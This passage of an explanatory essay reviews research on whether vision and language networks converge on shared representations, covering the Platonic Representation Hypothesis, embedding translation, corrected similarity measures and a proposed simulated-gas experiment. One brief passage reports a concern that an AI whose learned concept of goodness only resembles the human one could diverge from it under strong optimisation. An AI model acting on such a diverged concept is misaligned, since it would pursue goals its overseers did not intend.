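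Their mathematical argument assumes a true generative distribution. The world is a series of events drawn from a distribution P(Z), and every way of observing it is bijective, which means that each event has its own picture and its own sentence, so no information is lost. They then consider networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best such network gives observations a and b a similarity of

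log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. Replacing each picture with its own sentence leaves all these probabilities unchanged. So a network that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences should learn the same similarities.

With Alice's original bag of 90% and 10% coins, two heads have a similarity of 0.71 bits, and a head and a tail have −1.47 bits. These numbers are the same whether a network sees photographs of the flips or reads the words "heads" and "tails". If Bob's network watches a fair coin instead, all its similarities are zero. A network can't learn any of these similarities from text that says only that somebody flipped a coin. The derivation therefore needs a common distribution and complete observations, and according to the objection, embedded observers have neither. Huh and colleagues acknowledged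 that real observations lose information and suggested that the information two views share would limit how closely networks could agree.

Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision networks in 2024 and found that those that could do more tasks represented pictures more alike. They also compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures that a vision network placed nearest to the picture and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption, then measured the overlap. The overlap was greater for better language models, but it reached only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They left open whether 0.16 meant poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

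### Translation without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger claim about text in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They trained a program to translate one network's embeddings into another's without giving it any examples of the same text embedded by both networks.

The translator learned from two separate sets of a million passages, one embedded by each network. A second program classified embeddings as translated or genuine, and the translator learned to produce embeddings that the second program classified as genuine. Translating an embedding and then translating it back also had to give a result close to the original, and the translations had to preserve the relationships between embeddings.

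Jha and colleagues then tested the translator on new passages in batches of 8,192. For networks built on different base models, the translated embedding was closest to the correct target 82% to 100% of the time, compared with about 0.01% by chance. (Some networks built on the same base model matched almost perfectly even without translation.) The translator did much worse on medical records, where its accuracy for one pair of networks fell from 84% to 1%.

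This is impressive evidence that the networks organise text in similar ways. However, both sets of training passages came from one collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. The translator works by aligning two sets of embeddings, which is possible only if both come from similar distributions of text. The experiment therefore supplied a common distribution from the start, and the results on medical records suggest that this mattered.

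### Stricter measures of agreement

Some of the agreement in the earlier results came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two problems in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Many measures give higher similarity scores to embeddings with more dimensions, even when the embeddings are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours networks with more layers. Both problems can make larger networks seem to converge when they haven't.

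Their correction repeatedly shuffles the captions, so that pictures are paired with the wrong text, and recalculates the best match each time. The score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, τ, becomes the new zero:

corrected score = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0],

where s is the original score and 1 is a perfect match. If s is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, the corrected score is only 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 under a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 under the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two measures differ in scale and in what they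 compare, so it tests relationships and distances separately at each scale.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a problem with the nearest neighbours too. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the overlap between one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision network might now find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

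The overlap between pictures and text stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the earlier experiments had measured agreement about broad categories. More detailed captions increased the overlap, but only up to 100 to 250 words. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models no longer followed the earlier trend of agreeing more with vision models as they became more capable.

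These results damage the Platonic Representation Hypothesis more than natural abstraction, which concerns summaries and does not predict that observers will agree about every detail. Vision and language networks do seem to share categories such as cars and dogs, but Koepke and colleagues say we should expect this anyway from overlapping internet data.

### A shared world or a shared dataset?

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks on datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. Greater overlap generally made the networks more similar. In another set of experiments, they trained both networks on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but varied which features the networks learned to label. A network that labelled shapes and one that labelled digits were less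 similar than two that each labelled shape, digit and colour. This second result resembles the pixel game, where players grouped squares differently because they had different goals.

Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between the amount of overlap and the similarity of the networks. It was 0.360 for overlapping data, 0.566 for overlapping tasks and 0.747 when both increased together, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the experiments on tasks used a different dataset. The networks in each pair had the same architecture, so differences in size can't explain the trend. But even the networks that shared no examples learned from photographs of the same kinds of object, taken from the same collection. The experiments show that sharing particular examples affects how similar the networks become, but not how similar they would be if trained on unrelated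 collections.

Large networks are harder to train on separate data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data are unattainable at today's scale, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world is an open question. It argues that comparing vision and language helps because pictures and text overlap very little directly. The files do overlap very little, but the same people take the photographs and write the captions, and choose what to record in both. A network could learn from either source that dogs and leashes go together because people like to photograph and write about their pets.

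A philosophical criticism from 2026 goes further, arguing that more data would not solve the problem. People decide where satellites are pointed and at what resolution they record, which categories doctors use for medical scans, and which techniques are used to find the structure of proteins. Networks trained on all these sources would converge on the human-scale world as human instruments record it. The criticism accepts Wentworth and Lorell's theorem but disputes that latents satisfying its conditions generally exist in the world. Even temperature, their favourite example, corresponds to different microscopic quantities in an ideal gas and in radiation.

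This is a good reason not to infer too much from existing networks. It doesn't show that instruments create the patterns they record, since people who choose where to point a telescope don't control what they will see. If the world makes different people's records similar, shared data could also be evidence of a shared world.

*Representation biases* (2025) suggests another explanation, that networks may converge mainly on the features that are easiest to learn, whether or not those features matter most for what the networks do. It also considers a more optimistic possibility, that all learning systems face real constraints on which representations work.

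### Concepts as convergent evolution

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, develops the second possibility by comparing concepts to animal bodies. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast and efficiently. Squid hunt in the same seas but have no backbone, and their bodies are very different. Minds may likewise reach similar concepts when they face similar demands and learn in similar surroundings, but the concepts they reach still depend on how they are built.

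The most widely shared need is to save memory and computation. A complete description of an apple's atoms would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but for many purposes its position and momentum are enough. According to the post, aliens would therefore probably discover arithmetic and solid objects, but would have concepts such as chairs and money only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

Its main evidence that design also matters comes from image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but a change that people can barely see may make them label an apple as a toaster. Researchers trained other classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions. Fooling these required changes that made sense to people, such as turning a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline so that the white parts looked like snow. Both kinds of classifier learned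 from human-made pictures, so shared data alone did not give them the same concepts.

According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, most of the evidence for natural abstraction fits equally well with the weaker theory that similar learners converge on the same concepts. Those concepts may belong to the world or only to learners of that kind. A commenter replied that if learners only have to predict well and use few resources, the two theories hardly differ, because practically every mind faces those demands. How much the theories differ then depends on how many further similarities observers need in order to share a concept. They may need few to share the concept of pressure, but the classifiers suggest that they need more to share "apple".

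The post's author cares about this because of AI systems that seem to have learned a human concept of goodness. A capable AI should keep that concept if it is natural, but if the AI's concept only resembles the human one in familiar cases, strong optimisation could make the two concepts diverge.

### An experiment that could separate them

Part of the necessary design already exists. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) describes three networks with the same architecture, each trained from scratch on ten million images. One was trained on pictures of the everyday human world, another on pictures of cells and the third on satellite images. This varies the data much more than changing how many photographs two networks share. But the dataset and the part of the world it shows change together, so either could cause a difference between the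 networks.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the world and the selection of data independently. Simulated boxes of gas would be a good place to start, because the experimenter would know their laws and control every recording. One network could receive measurements of the forces on the walls of its box, while another, with a different design and task, receives measurements of the light scattered by molecules in a separate box. Neither would learn from human text or labels. A third network would receive data from a simulated world with different laws, where molecules lose energy at every collision and a gas left alone never settles at a stable temperature.

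After training, the experimenter would have the first two networks observe new boxes of gas, each through its own sensors, and compare their embeddings using a corrected measure and many examples. If the world's laws produce shared concepts, both networks should represent something like pressure and temperature, and their embeddings should be more similar to each other than to the third network's. This similarity should persist if their designs and goals change further, as long as the networks remain capable.

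The experimenter would then repeat the training with selected data. In one version, the same person would choose the recordings for both networks, perhaps keeping only dramatic events. In another, two people with different interests would each choose the recordings for one network. If agreement depends mainly on having the same selector, the shared-data explanation is right about these networks. If agreement hardly changes, the laws of the simulated world probably explain most of it.

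No version of this experiment could keep the world the same and make the data completely unrelated, because recordings of one world will always have something in common. Nor could the experiment show that the real world is as easy to summarise as a box of gas. A more realistic version might use cameras and microphones left running in many places, with no one choosing the interesting moments. People would still have built the instruments and decided where to put them.
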